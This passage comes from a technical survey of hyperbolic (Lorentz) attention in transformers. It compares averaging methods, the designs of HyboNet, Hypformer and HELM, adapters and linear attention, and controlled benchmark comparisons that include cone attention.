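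The midpoint stays near the origin because the shortest path between two branches runs back towards the root. How far back it runs depends on the angle between them. In the first section, two points at radius 10 and one degree apart behaved as if their paths from the root had split at depth 4.7, and their midpoint lies at radius 5.4. At c = 1, the midpoint of two distant points at equal radii is between 0 and about 0.7 units farther out than the split, so it approximates their common ancestor well.

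### Unequal weights

Attention seldom gives two values the same weight, and the centroid and the Fréchet mean then separate. Alvarado puts one value at the origin and another at radius r, with weight w on the second. At c = 1, the Fréchet mean has radius wr, and the centroid has radius

artanh(w sinh r / (1 − w + w cosh r)).

With r = 10 and w = 0.1, the Fréchet mean lies at radius 1 and the centroid at 3.9. With w = 0.9, they lie at 9 and 6.1. The centroid stays closer to the middle because squared Lorentzian distance grows exponentially, so being far from any value adds a large penalty, even if that value has a small weight.

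For two values that are far apart, the centroid lies about

ln(w₁/w₂) / (2√c)

from their midpoint, on the side of the heavier value. The distance between the values does not appear in this expression. When the weights come from a softmax, ln(w₁/w₂) is the difference between the two scores, so at c = 1 a lead of 4 in the score moves the centroid only 2 units from the midpoint.

This has a large effect on values deep in a tree. The next table puts two values at radius 10 and 90 degrees apart, and gives the radius of each average:

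| Weight on the first value | Tangent-space mean | Fréchet mean | Lorentz centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 9.06 | 8.07 | 1.50 |
| 99% | 9.90 | 9.81 | 2.65 |

Even with 99% of the weight on one leaf, the centroid lies nearly three-quarters of the way back to the root. That leaf would need about 99.99% of the weight to keep the centroid at radius 5. The effect is milder for values at radius 2.78, where the lift puts a typical 64-dimensional vector. With 90% of the weight on one of these values, the Fréchet mean has radius 2.30 and the centroid has radius 1.46.

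Zhang and colleagues found that the Einstein midpoint matched the accuracy of a fully converged Fréchet mean in batch normalisation, which centres a batch of points on their average. This result may not apply to attention, because batch normalisation gives every point the same weight and attention depends on unequal weights. The comparison of the two means by Chen, Han and colleagues is more relevant, but they report it only in a footnote and without scores.

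### When moving towards the root helps

Moving towards the root is useful when the task is to find what several items have in common. If "poodle" and "beagle" get equal weight and lie on neighbouring branches, their centroid falls close to where "dog" should be. Jang and colleagues use the Einstein midpoint for a similar purpose in a model that matches images with long captions. They summarise the features of a caption's tokens in one point, then train the model to represent how the whole caption relates to its parts.

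The same movement is harmful when the answer depends on a particular leaf. To identify which breed a text mentions, a model must distinguish "poodle" from "beagle", but pairs of breeds on different branches below "dog" can all have centroids close to "dog". Putting more attention weight on one breed moves the centroid toward it only slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the weight ratio.

Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *HypRAG*, met this problem in document retrieval, where a model averages a document's token vectors into one. They prove that the centroid's time coordinate is smaller than the tokens' average time coordinate unless all the tokens coincide. Their method, the Outward Einstein Midpoint, therefore gives distant tokens more weight by multiplying each token's weight by the square of its time coordinate before taking the centroid. At c = 1 and large radii, a token one unit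 farther out gets about 7.4 times the weight.

One paper compared several averaging methods on MTEB, a collection of text-embedding tasks. According to its formulas, the method labelled "naive" is the Lorentz centroid. The method labelled "Einstein midpoint" multiplies the hyperboloid coordinates by an extra factor of the time coordinate, so it already favours tokens far from the origin.

| Extra factor in each token's weight | Label in the paper | Average MTEB score |
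|---|---|---|
| None | Naive pooling | 47.07 |
| Time coordinate | Einstein midpoint | 50.33 |
| Time coordinate squared | Outward Einstein Midpoint | 56.41 |

A flat model with the same architecture and training scored 54.11, which was 7 points better than the hyperbolic model with the plain centroid. The hyperbolic model's advantage therefore depended on how it averaged the tokens.

Giving distant points extra weight does not always move the average outwards. In the two-point example it changes nothing, because both values have the same time coordinate. It can also move the average inwards, so Madhu and colleagues are wrong to state as a theorem that their method always gives a radius at least as large as the version with a single factor of the time coordinate. One counterexample has a point at radius 2 and two more at radius 3, both perpendicular to the first and on opposite sides of the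 origin. At c = 1 and with equal starting weights, the average has radius 0.15 with no extra factor, 0.063 with the time coordinate and 0.025 with its square. The two distant points pull in opposite directions, so giving them more weight brings the average closer to the origin.

### What recent systems choose

Networks that keep their values on the hyperboloid often use the Lorentz centroid, because it has a simple formula and does not depend on an origin. *Latte*, which classifies brain recordings, uses it. *Lorentzian Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) adopted it for graphs on the grounds that a tangent-space mean is a true centroid only in the tangent space. Gulcehre and colleagues had earlier chosen the Einstein midpoint because it moves with the values when they are all translated or rotated.

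*HexFormer* (Alyoussef, Bdeir and colleagues, 2026) returned to the tangent-space mean at the origin for image classification, mainly for numerical stability. With AdamW, a standard optimiser, four of five runs with the centroid failed with NaN values, while all five with the tangent-space mean finished. The learning rate listed for the centroid version is about ten times as high, which may be a misprint or may have contributed to the failures. On CIFAR-100, the tangent-space mean scored 75.65% and the centroid 75.38%, averaged over ten runs, a gap smaller than the typical variation between runs. Each training step took 197 milliseconds with the tangent-space mean, 188 with the centroid and 46 with the flat transformer.

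Division by √(−c⟨s,s⟩) plausibly causes the failures. Alyoussef and colleagues describe averaging a value of norm 10⁸ with one at the origin. Rounding makes the time and space parts of s equal, so the computed ⟨s,s⟩ is 0 and the program divides by zero. In 32-bit arithmetic at c = 1, a single value can cause this once its norm reaches 4,096, because 4,096² + 1 rounds back to 4,096².

A common safeguard is to force the divisor to be at least 10⁻⁸, but Alyoussef and colleagues calculate that this can produce gradients of about 10¹⁵. Forcing it to be at least 1 prevents these huge gradients. When the weights sum to one, this leaves every correct result unchanged, because −⟨v_i,v_j⟩ is at least 1/c for any two values and the exact divisor is therefore never below 1. The output can still be inaccurate if the values are too far from the origin.

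The ordinary weighted sum of flat values is the best choice for a first test of Lorentz distance as an attention score, because only the comparison between queries and keys then differs from standard attention. To test the average itself, Alvarado recommends keeping the values and weights fixed and changing only the method of averaging.

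## Choosing how much of the network to make hyperbolic

A network can use hyperbolic geometry at a single step or in every layer. The smallest change is to make only the output hyperbolic. A flat network produces a vector, the exponential map places it on the hyperboloid, and a classifier or training loss compares it with other points by hyperbolic distance. Alvarado notes that the hyperbolic distances still influence the flat layers, because training gradients pass through the distances to reach those layers. Many image–text models work this way.

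The next option is to compute the attention scores in hyperbolic space and keep the rest of the network Euclidean, as in the antibody model AgForce. Gulcehre and colleagues also averaged the values in hyperbolic space, but kept the rest of the transformer Euclidean.

A third option starts from a pretrained flat model. Its weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a few small added matrices, called adapters, which compute in hyperbolic space.

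The most thorough option is to keep every hidden state on the hyperboloid, from the first embedding to the final prediction. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the field in a similar way and adds a group of state-space models, which process a sequence by updating a running state instead of using attention.

### How curved layers can collapse into flat ones

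Alvarado's result that a stack of tangent-space layers at one origin o reduces to a flat network takes only a few lines to prove. Each layer applies the logarithmic map, then a flat function f, then the exponential map:

F₁ = exp_o ∘ f₁ ∘ log_o

Here ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. Stacking two such layers gives

F₂ ∘ F₁ = exp_o ∘ f₂ ∘ (log_o ∘ exp_o) ∘ f₁ ∘ log_o.

The two maps in brackets undo each other, which leaves exp_o ∘ (f₂ ∘ f₁) ∘ log_o. Repeating the step for L layers gives

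F_L ∘ … ∘ F₁ = exp_o ∘ (f_L ∘ … ∘ f₁) ∘ log_o.

Only the first and last maps remain, whatever weights, biases and activation functions the f's contain. The maps between layers still cancel if each layer has its own curvature, as long as each layer's logarithmic map uses the same curvature as the previous layer's exponential map.

The collapse requires every layer to return to the same tangent space and do nothing on the hyperboloid itself. Several operations break it:

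- scoring queries against keys by hyperbolic distance
- averaging several states with the Lorentz centroid or the Fréchet mean
- adding a bias as a step that starts from the current point instead of the origin
- updating a state in the tangent space at that state

A hyperbolic distance in the loss leaves the collapsed stack flat but can change what it learns.

The proof uses only that the two maps undo each other, so it also applies to the lift, which is undone by reading off a point's space coordinates. A layer that changes only the space coordinates and then recomputes the time coordinate is therefore a flat layer too. Keeping every state on the hyperboloid is not enough to make a network's computation hyperbolic.

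### Projection

Three systems use a complete hyperbolic block. Chen, Han and colleagues built HyboNet for translation and knowledge graphs. Yang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Hypformer*, designed a transformer for very large graphs. He, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *HELM*, trained hyperbolic language models with up to a billion parameters.

| Step | HyboNet | Hypformer | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
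| Projection | Linear layer with capped length | Linear layer that can change the curvature | Same type as Hypformer |
| Attention score | Squared Lorentzian distance | Dot product of transformed space coordinates | Squared Lorentzian distance |
| Average | Lorentz centroid | Sum of space coordinates, then lift | Lorentz centroid |
| Normalisation | Only the cap | LayerNorm on space coordinates | RMSNorm on space coordinates |
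| Residual connection | Input added as a bias | Sum of space coordinates in the attention layer | Weighted centroid |
| Position encoding | Added as a bias | Midpoint with a second vector | Rotation of space coordinates |

The projection produces the queries, keys and values. In all three systems, it is a form of the standard Lorentz linear layer, which ends with a lift. If a point has time coordinate x₀ and space coordinates x_s, the new space coordinates are

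W x_s + w₀x₀ + b.

This is a flat linear layer with one extra input, x₀, which is close to the length of x_s when x_s is long. The extra input prevents the collapse.

It also lets the layer represent a boost, the hyperbolic counterpart of shifting every point in the same direction. A boost moves the origin but preserves distances between points. Chen, Han and colleagues prove that a linear layer in the tangent space at the origin can only perform a relaxed form of rotation and includes no boost except the identity. A trained Lorentz layer need not be a boost, though, since, as Alvarado points out, a learned map onto the hyperboloid can change distances freely.

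HyboNet's practical version uses the matrix only to set the direction of the new space coordinates. A sigmoid multiplied by a constant λ sets their length, so the length never exceeds λ. At c = 1, every output lies within arsinh λ of the origin, which is about 3 for λ = 10. Chen, Han and colleagues acknowledge that this version relaxes their fully hyperbolic layer. Yang, Verma and colleagues removed the cap because it limits what the layer can express.

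Hypformer's layer can also move its output from curvature −c₁ to −c₂ by multiplying all the coordinates by √(c₁/c₂). This changes the units of the space but not the shape of the embedding. HELM uses the same layer, but its printed formula inverts the ratio and puts the output on a hyperboloid with the input's curvature.

### Attention and normalisation

To combine its attention heads, HELM joins their space coordinates into one long vector and recomputes a single time coordinate.

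Normalisation keeps the size of vectors steady from layer to layer. Chen, Han and colleagues left it out of HyboNet because a hyperbolic mean and variance are hard to define, and relied on λ to control the scale. Hypformer and HELM apply the standard methods, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, to the space coordinates and then lift the result. By the argument above, the normalisation itself is a flat operation.

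RMSNorm also removes most of the information in the radius. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its components, so doubling the vector does not change the output. He et al. prove this invariance and present it as a source of stability. But if radius represents depth in a hierarchy, a general token and a specific one in the same direction become identical after normalization.

RMSNorm also has a learned gain for each coordinate. The gains start at 1, and while they stay there, RMSNorm gives every vector of n components a norm of √n. The smaller HELM models are 384 components wide, so every token enters the attention layer with norm 19.6, which is a radius of 3.67 at c = 1. The time coordinate is then the same for all tokens and acts as a constant bias in the next projection. Learned gains can make the radius vary again, but only with a token's direction. The residual path bypasses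 the normalisation and keeps the original radius, but HELM normalises again before each attention and feedforward layer and before the final prediction.

### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Ordinary addition doesn't work for points on the hyperboloid, so each system needs a substitute.

HyboNet uses the input's space coordinates as the bias of the last linear layer in the block. HELM takes a weighted Lorentz centroid of the input and the output.

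Combining a block's input and output with a centroid differs from adding them. In a flat network, a block that outputs zero leaves its input unchanged. On the hyperboloid, the equivalent of zero is the origin, and an equally weighted centroid moves the input halfway toward it. Three such blocks would move a point from radius 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. Unequal weights can weaken or strengthen this pull. To leave the input unchanged, a hyperbolic block has to output a copy of it.

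### Position encodings

Attention doesn't encode token order by itself, so a language model has to add information about each token's position. HyboNet learns a vector for each position and adds it as the bias of a linear layer. All positions share that layer's matrix, so this method adds few parameters.

Hypformer applies a linear layer to a token's vector x to get a second point p, then takes the midpoint of x and p. The printed formula computes p from x alone, so two copies of the same token at different positions in a sequence would get the same encoding.

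HELM adapts rotary encoding, which many flat language models use. It splits the space coordinates of each query and key into pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so the time coordinate stays the same and the point remains on the hyperboloid. If the query is at position i and the key is at position j, the score is

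−(squared Lorentzian distance) = 2/c + 2(R_i q_s)·(R_j k_s) − 2q₀k₀,

where R_i and R_j are the rotations. Rotating both vectors back by R_i shows that the dot product depends only on j − i. The score therefore depends on the query, the key and the distance between them in the text, but not on where the pair occurs. This is ordinary rotary attention plus the penalty on long keys from the section on attention weights.

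He and colleagues also prove that the score's upper bound falls with distance in the text, but that for any chosen distance, some query and key score highest at that distance. Replacing the rotations with Hypformer's learned encoding lowered the average score on five tests from 24.0% to 23.7% in a dense model, where every token uses all the weights. In a mixture of experts, where each token uses only some of the weights, the average fell from 24.2% to 24.0%. These differences are too small to settle which encoding is better.

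### Experts with different curvatures

After attention, a feedforward layer processes each token separately. In HELM's main model, this layer is a mixture of experts, and each expert has its own curvature, with values of c initially spread from 0.1 to 2. He and colleagues motivate this with measurements from existing language models, in which the local curvature of token embeddings varied widely and was mostly negative.

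However, the different curvatures do not let the experts compute anything new. An expert with curvature −c_i multiplies its input by a = √(c/c_i), applies its layers, and divides the output by a. An expert at the model's own curvature can give exactly the same output if its gate weights are multiplied by a and its biases outside the gate are divided by a. Training can produce these weights and biases, so varying the curvature mainly changes the scale at which each expert starts.

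In the 120-million-parameter model, varying the curvature gave an average of 24.2% on the five tests, compared with 23.7% when every expert had c = 1. If this gain is real, it probably comes from the different starting scales.

### Translation with more or less curvature

Chen, Han and colleagues compared three of the levels on English–German translation: a flat transformer, the model by Gulcehre and colleagues with curved attention only, and HyboNet. The table gives BLEU scores:

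| Dataset and model width | Flat | Curved attention only | HyboNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT'14, 64 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| WMT'14, 64 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| WMT'14, 128 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| WMT'14, 256 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 26.2 |
| WMT'14, 512 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 28.2 |

Scores rise from left to right in every row. On WMT'14, HyboNet's lead over the flat model shrinks from 2.7 points at width 64 to 0.9 at width 512, as expected from the argument about crowding. For the widest models, Chen, Han and colleagues took the flat and curved-attention scores from the original papers.

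HyboNet differs from the flat model in more than curvature. It has no layer normalisation, caps the length of its vectors, and uses an extra matrix for positions. The comparison does not include a flat transformer with the same three changes, so it does not show how much they contribute.

Chen, Han and colleagues also tested whether the trained models represented grammar, by training a probe to reconstruct each sentence's dependency tree from the hidden states. A dependency tree links every word to the word it modifies. The probe placed 36% of the links correctly for the flat model, 50% for the model with only curved attention and 59% for HyboNet. It identified the root word in 12%, 49% and 64% of sentences, respectively. The probe worked in hyperbolic space for all three models, which may have put the flat one at a disadvantage.

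### Adapters for trained language models

To try hyperbolic layers in a large language model with the least compute, researchers can adapt an existing model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

*Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang, B et al., 2025) introduces HypLoRA, which performs the low-rank step directly in hyperbolic space. If an adapter instead mapped a flat vector to the hyperboloid, returned it to the tangent space at the origin to apply BA, and then mapped the result to the hyperboloid and back, the maps would cancel, leaving ordinary LoRA.

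Their motivation is that token frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common tokens and many rare ones. Patil and colleagues add that common, abstract tokens tend to lie near the origin of a model's embedding space and rare, specific ones farther out. This pattern is consistent with a hierarchy, but frequency alone could also produce it.

B. Yang and colleagues tested HypLoRA on arithmetic and commonsense reasoning with several base models and reported substantial improvements. *HypEHR* (2026), which applies hyperbolic geometry to questions about health records, gives HypLoRA's largest gain in mathematical reasoning as 13%. Alvarado recommends comparing a hyperbolic adapter with a flat one that has the same checkpoint, rank, number of trainable parameters and training examples.

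### Language models trained from scratch

HELM tests whether hyperbolic geometry helps when a model uses it from the start. He et al. trained the models on about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained flat models with the LLaMA and DeepSeek-V3 designs, using the same data, tokenizer, learning rates and dimensions.

Alvarado quotes three-run averages for the dense models, which have 115 million parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four answers each, guessing gives 25%; HELM scored 25.6% and the flat model 23.4%. On CommonsenseQA, which has five answers per question, guessing gives 20%; HELM scored 20.3% and the flat model 20.9%.

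The preprint of *HELM* has slightly different scores for these models and also covers the larger ones:

| Model | Parameters | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 25 | 20 | 24 |
| Flat, dense | 115 million | 23.8 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| HELM, dense | 115 million | 25.8 | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Flat, mixture of experts | 120 million | 24.2 | 19.2 | 22.8 |
| HELM, mixture of experts | 120 million | 24.7 | 19.3 | 24.2 |
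| Flat, mixture of experts | 1 billion | 23.6 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| HELM, mixture of experts | 1 billion | 25.9 | 19.8 | 24.9 |

The billion-parameter HELM beat its flat counterpart on all five tests, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. But its average score was less than one point above guessing, and the flat model's was almost exactly at guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four answers, the two scored 23.7% and 22.7%, while guessing would score about 25%. Neither model had learned enough to do these tests, so their scores are weak evidence of which one reasons better.

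Differences of this size can arise without any difference in knowledge. A model that picks some answer letters more often than others can score slightly above or below chance, because correct answers are not spread evenly over the letters. The largest gain, the abstract's "up to 4%", came on OpenbookQA, where the smaller mixture scored 27.4% and its flat counterpart 23.4%. That test has 500 questions, so the gap is 20 questions. The same HELM model has an ARC-Challenge score of 23.5% in the main results and 24.1% in a later comparison.

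The scores are low because the models were trained on only five billion tokens, or about five per parameter for the largest model. Training stopped there, He and colleagues say, because computation was limited. Loss on unseen text would have been a more sensitive measure, since it improves long before a small model can answer exam questions.

Scaling up also required making less of the model hyperbolic. In the smaller models, each token's embedding was a trainable point on the hyperboloid. This made the billion-parameter model unstable, so He and colleagues trained only the space coordinates, as ordinary flat embeddings, and computed the time coordinate from them to place each embedding on the hyperboloid.

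In a November 2026 survey, Alvarado leaves open whether any advantage grows with the training budget. He or she proposes varying the model size and the number of tokens while matching the computation, then testing sentences that differ in grammatical depth but not in length or word frequency. If hyperbolic geometry helps by representing hierarchy, the gain should be larger for deeper sentences, and removing the curved operation should eliminate it.

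### Pairwise scores and fast attention kernels

Each attention head computes N² scores for N tokens. For 40,000 tokens, that is 1.6 billion scores, which take up 6.4 gigabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. Training may need several copies of these scores.

Fast attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, avoid storing this table by computing dot products, softmax weights and weighted sums in small blocks on the graphics processor. Squared Lorentzian distance fits these kernels because it reduces to a dot product. The Lorentz centroid also fits, because the kernel can return the weighted sum of all d + 1 value coordinates and the program can then rescale each output onto the hyperboloid.

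A standard attention kernel can't use the Lorentz distance, because the program has to apply arcosh to each score before the softmax. The program needs either a modified kernel or enough memory to store the full table of scores.

Rounding errors also prevented Chen, Han and colleagues from speeding up HyboNet with half-precision (16-bit) training, and they describe the model as slower than flat networks.

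HELM took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to train as the flat models. The billion-parameter version took about 72 hours on four A800 processors, compared with 40 for the flat model. In 72 hours, the flat model could have trained on about 1.8 times as many tokens.

HELM reduces memory during text generation with latent attention, a method from DeepSeek's flat models. The model stores a short vector from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, instead of storing them all. In the billion-parameter model, this takes 320 numbers per token and layer instead of about 1,800. The saving comes from the compression, so a flat model can get the same benefit.

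### Linear-time attention

Another way to avoid N² scores is to change the order of the calculation. Suppose the unnormalised weight of a key is φ(q)·φ(k), for some function φ that returns nonnegative vectors. The output for a query is then

Σ_j (φ(q)·φ(k_j)) v_j / Σ_j φ(q)·φ(k_j).

φ(q) is the same in every term of both sums, so the program can add up the products of keys and values once and reuse the total for every query. This takes on the order of N·d² operations instead of N²·d, which is about 1,600 times fewer when N = 100,000 and d = 64.

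Hypformer applies this method to the space coordinates. Its function φ sets negative components to zero, divides by a learned number, raises each component to a power p, and restores the vector's length. Setting p above 1 makes attention more selective.

The drawback is that the score no longer uses Lorentz distance. Hypformer's attention weights come from dot products of transformed space coordinates, its average is a Euclidean sum, and its normalisation is also Euclidean. Judging by its formulas, the block is hyperbolic mainly in that each linear layer receives a time coordinate. *Hyperbolic Heterogeneous Graph Transformer* extends the same approach to graphs with several types of node. *Hgformer*, a recommendation model, instead approximates hyperbolic cross-attention in linear time, with a theoretical bound on the error.

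Yang, Verma and colleagues ran Hypformer with both kinds of attention on an A100 GPU. Softmax attention based on hyperbolic distance ran out of memory above 40,000 nodes, while linear attention handled 200,000. Linear attention used about a tenth of the memory and cut training time by more than half on three graphs, for example from 37.4 to 16.3 milliseconds per epoch on Amazon2M. It was also slightly more accurate on three citation networks.

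Linear attention allowed Hypformer to train on Papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million nodes, where three earlier hyperbolic models ran out of memory. Hypformer scored 66.1% and SGFormer, a flat graph transformer, scored 65.8%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Hypformer led by 0.3 to 0.9 points on three other large graphs. It led by more on Cora (85.0% to 83.2%), although Cora is not especially tree-like. The two models differ in several ways besides curvature.

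### Deciding where to stop

A stack of tangent-space layers that share one origin can be replaced by a flat stack that computes the same function without the intermediate maps. The flat stack is faster and avoids the maps' rounding errors, so any curvature should go into the output or the loss.

For most other projects, a sensible first step is to use a hyperbolic attention score in an otherwise Euclidean network. This leaves the normalisation, residual connections and position encoding unchanged, and with squared Lorentzian distance it can use existing kernels. If the geometry does not help, removing it means changing one formula. If the model already exists and is too expensive to retrain, an adapter is the natural alternative.

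Keeping every state on the hyperboloid is worth trying when the representation has to be narrow, since HyboNet's advantage in translation was largest for narrow representations. Before committing to this design, it makes sense to check which steps still depend on the curvature. A simple test is to replace the time coordinate entering each linear layer with its average over the tokens. If the outputs barely change, the linear layers are effectively flat, and only the attention scores, averages and residual connections can still make the network hyperbolic.

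New coordinate systems may make complete blocks simpler. In *PVFormer*, Shi, Sebe and colleagues (2026) argue that the limits of the Poincaré ball and the constraint on the Lorentz time coordinate force existing designs to use projections or detours through tangent space. They use proper velocity coordinates, which at c = 1 are the space coordinates of the hyperboloid alone. Any vector is a valid point in these coordinates. Their attention score replaces the distance between a query and a key with a Busemann function, which measures how far a point lies towards a chosen direction at infinity.

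## Controlled comparisons with dot-product attention

A fair test of Lorentz distance changes only the attention score. Most published comparisons also change the temperature, the way the layer averages the values, or the function that turns scores into weights. In the tests closest to this standard, hyperbolic distance clearly beat the dot product on strings of nested brackets, made no measurable difference on five graphs, and did slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

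### What to hold fixed

Alvarado treats the score, the average and the residual connection as three separate comparisons, even within one transformer. A test of the score should therefore use the ordinary weighted sum of flat values in both the Lorentz and dot-product versions, with the same normalisation, position encoding and softmax. It should also check whether the normalisation gives every key the same length. If it does, the squared Lorentzian distance produces ordinary dot-product attention, and the two versions no longer differ.

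The hyperbolic and dot-product versions need the same number of heads and head width, and about the same number of parameters. The lift adds no parameters, and pseudo-polar coordinates add one output per head for each query and key, which is usually too little to matter.

Temperature is a common source of unfairness in these comparisons. Standard attention divides its scores by a fixed √d, while hyperbolic layers often learn their temperature, so a hyperbolic layer could perform better just because it can adjust how sharp its attention is. Both versions should learn the temperature, starting from values that give their scores a similar spread. The best learning rate may also differ, so each version should get the same number of tuning runs, with settings chosen on validation data.

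The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and results vary from seed to seed. Running both versions with the same seeds and data splits gives one difference per seed. If n differences have mean m and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference is

m ± t·s/√n,

where t is 2.78 for five seeds, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for twenty. When s is one point, it takes more than 30 seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point.

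A well-matched test can show that one score is better without showing why. The switch from dot product to Lorentz distance replaces a product with a distance, makes the score grow more slowly at long range, and curves the space. Intermediate scores can separate these changes. At c = 1, the Lorentz distance equals 2 arsinh(L/2), where L² is the squared Lorentzian distance. Putting the Euclidean distance in place of L gives a flat score that grows just as slowly:

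| Score, each with its own learned temperature | Change from the row above |
|---|---|
| q·k | – |
| −‖q − k‖² | Product to distance |
| −2 arsinh(‖q − k‖/2) | Slower growth |
| −D(q,k) | Flat to curved |

The last two rows differ only by the discount (q₀ − k₀)², described in the section on attention weights, so the difference in their results measures the effect of curvature alone. None of the published tests below includes all four scores.

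### The first experiments

Gulcehre and colleagues began their 2018 experiments with synthetic scale-free graphs, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. They trained a small transformer, whose three layers shared weights, on two tasks: predicting whether two nodes were linked and predicting the number of steps between them. With the same capacity, hyperbolic attention predicted links better than Euclidean attention in graphs of 1,000 and 1,200 nodes. But the graph generator scatters points in a hyperbolic disk and links nearby ones, so the data suited hyperbolic distance by construction.

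The next task was Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about simple two-dimensional scenes. The baseline was a relation network, which applies a small network to every pair of objects and adds up the results. The best hyperbolic model scored 99.2%, compared with 96% for the original relation network. With only two units in the part that processes pairs, hyperbolic attention led by about 20 points. The standard relation network has no attention and weights every pair equally, so that gap includes the benefit of adding attention of any kind.

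On CLEVR, which contains similar questions about rendered three-dimensional scenes, Gulcehre and colleagues also tried Euclidean attention. Hyperbolic attention with sigmoid weights did best at each capacity they tested. At the standard capacity it scored 95.7%, compared with a published 95.5% for the plain relation network.

Their English–German translation results show why the weighting function has to match. The table gives BLEU scores:

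| Attention | Tiny model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, softmax | 17.3 | 27.1 |
| Hyperbolic, softmax, pseudo-polar | 17.5 | 27.0 |
| Hyperbolic, sigmoid, pseudo-polar | 18.0 | 27.5 |

The hyperbolic model with a sigmoid outscores the dot-product model with softmax by 0.7 at the tiny size and 0.4 at the base size. When both models use softmax, the differences are 0.2 and −0.1. Switching the hyperbolic model from softmax to sigmoid therefore added 0.5 at each size. Gulcehre and colleagues did not report translation results for dot-product attention with a sigmoid, so the sigmoid might have helped that model just as much.

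These differences are also close to the noise. The published score for the flat base model was 27.3, and Gulcehre and colleagues got 27.1 when they retrained it with a newer version of the code. In the largest configuration, their best hyperbolic model scored 28.45, compared with 28.3 for their own flat run and 28.4 for the published flat model.

A later study, *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* (2026), tests their layer and several others that pool a set of feature vectors into one, using three animal datasets called Elephant, Fox and Tiger. Hyperbolic layers consistently had a higher ROC AUC than a Euclidean pooling layer based on Hopfield networks, which are models of associative memory. The study compares whole layer designs, so it does not isolate the effect of the score.

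### Scoring a pair by its shared ancestor

*Coneheads* (Tseng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed cone attention, which scores a query and a key by how specific their nearest shared ancestor in a tree is, instead of by the distance between them. The nearest shared ancestor of "poodle" and "beagle" is "dog", while that of "poodle" and "oak" is the more general "living thing", so a "poodle" query gives more weight to "beagle" than to "oak".

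Cone attention can rank keys differently from distance-based attention. Suppose that in a tree the query has depth r, the key has depth s and their deepest shared ancestor has depth a. The distance between them is r + s − 2a, so distance-based attention gives a deeper key a lower score even if a stays the same. Cone attention uses only a. For the query "poodle", it gives "beagle" and a particular strain of beagle the same score, while distance-based attention ranks the strain lower.

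Tseng and colleagues find the ancestor using half-space coordinates, which give every point of hyperbolic space a horizontal position and a positive height. General concepts lie higher than specific ones. Each point has an entailment cone that opens downwards, and the shared ancestor is the lowest point whose cone contains both the query and the key.

In the simpler version, called umbral, the cones have straight sides and widen by a fixed amount u for each unit of height they descend. If the query and key have heights h_q and h_k and a horizontal gap g between them, the ancestor's height is

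H = max(h_q, h_k, (h_q + h_k)/2 + g/(2u)).

The third term is the height at which lines rising from the two points meet. If one point lies inside the other's cone, the upper point is the ancestor, and the maximum equals its height. The attention weight is proportional to exp(−γH), where γ sets the sharpness.

Tseng and colleagues used u ≈ 0.1. For two points at height 1, a gap of 0.2 puts their ancestor at height 2, and a gap of 1 puts it at height 6. With γ = 1, the first pair gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of the second. The other version, penumbral, has curved sides and a more complicated formula.

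The score uses the ancestor's height directly, which shrinks exponentially with hyperbolic depth. Moving an ancestor from one to two units below height 1 lowers H by 0.23, while moving it from five to six units below lowers H by only 0.004. Cone attention therefore sharply separates distant relatives from close ones, but barely distinguishes degrees of closeness among close relatives unless γ is large.

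Tseng and colleagues changed only the score and averaged the values in flat space throughout, which makes this a cleaner test than the one in 2018. The table gives BLEU for German–English translation with a 39.5-million-parameter model, and accuracy for a small image classifier on ImageNet after 300 passes through the data:

| Score | Translation | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 34.56 | 72.05% |
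| Penumbral cones | 35.56 | 72.67% |
| Umbral cones | 35.07 | 73.14% |
| Hyperbolic distance, hyperboloid | 33.80 | Training failed |
| Hyperbolic distance, half-space | 32.54 | Training failed |
| Euclidean distance | 34.68 | 71.25% |

Cone attention beat the dot product on both tasks, while hyperbolic distance did worse than the dot product on both. On translation, the gain from cones is much larger than the variation between seeds. Over five seeds, the dot product averaged 34.59 (standard deviation 0.12) and penumbral cones averaged 35.41 (standard deviation 0.14).

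The poor result for hyperbolic distance is harder to interpret. Tseng and colleagues kept the training settings released with each model, which they assumed suited the dot product. Cone attention still did best, but the settings may have hurt the distance score more. The choice of map onto the hyperbolic space also had a large effect on the distance score, which was 30.59 BLEU with the exponential map and 33.80 with pseudo-polar coordinates. This 3.2-point difference is over four times the gap between the pseudo-polar score and the dot product's.

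Tseng and colleagues suggest that cone attention does well because it forces scores to be consistent. If x is similar to y, and y to z, then x should be fairly similar to z. The dot product can violate this. For example, (5,5) has a dot product of 5 with both (1,0) and (0,1), but those two have a dot product of 0 with each other. However, any distance is also consistent in this way because of the triangle inequality, so consistency cannot explain why cone attention beats distance-based attention.

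The gains were smaller on other tasks. On WikiText-103, a language-modelling benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, penumbral cones lowered the perplexity of a 247-million-parameter model from 20.86 to 20.72 (lower is better), but umbral cones raised it to 21.16. Training was usually 7% to 22% slower than with the dot product.

### Scoring a key by its depth along a direction

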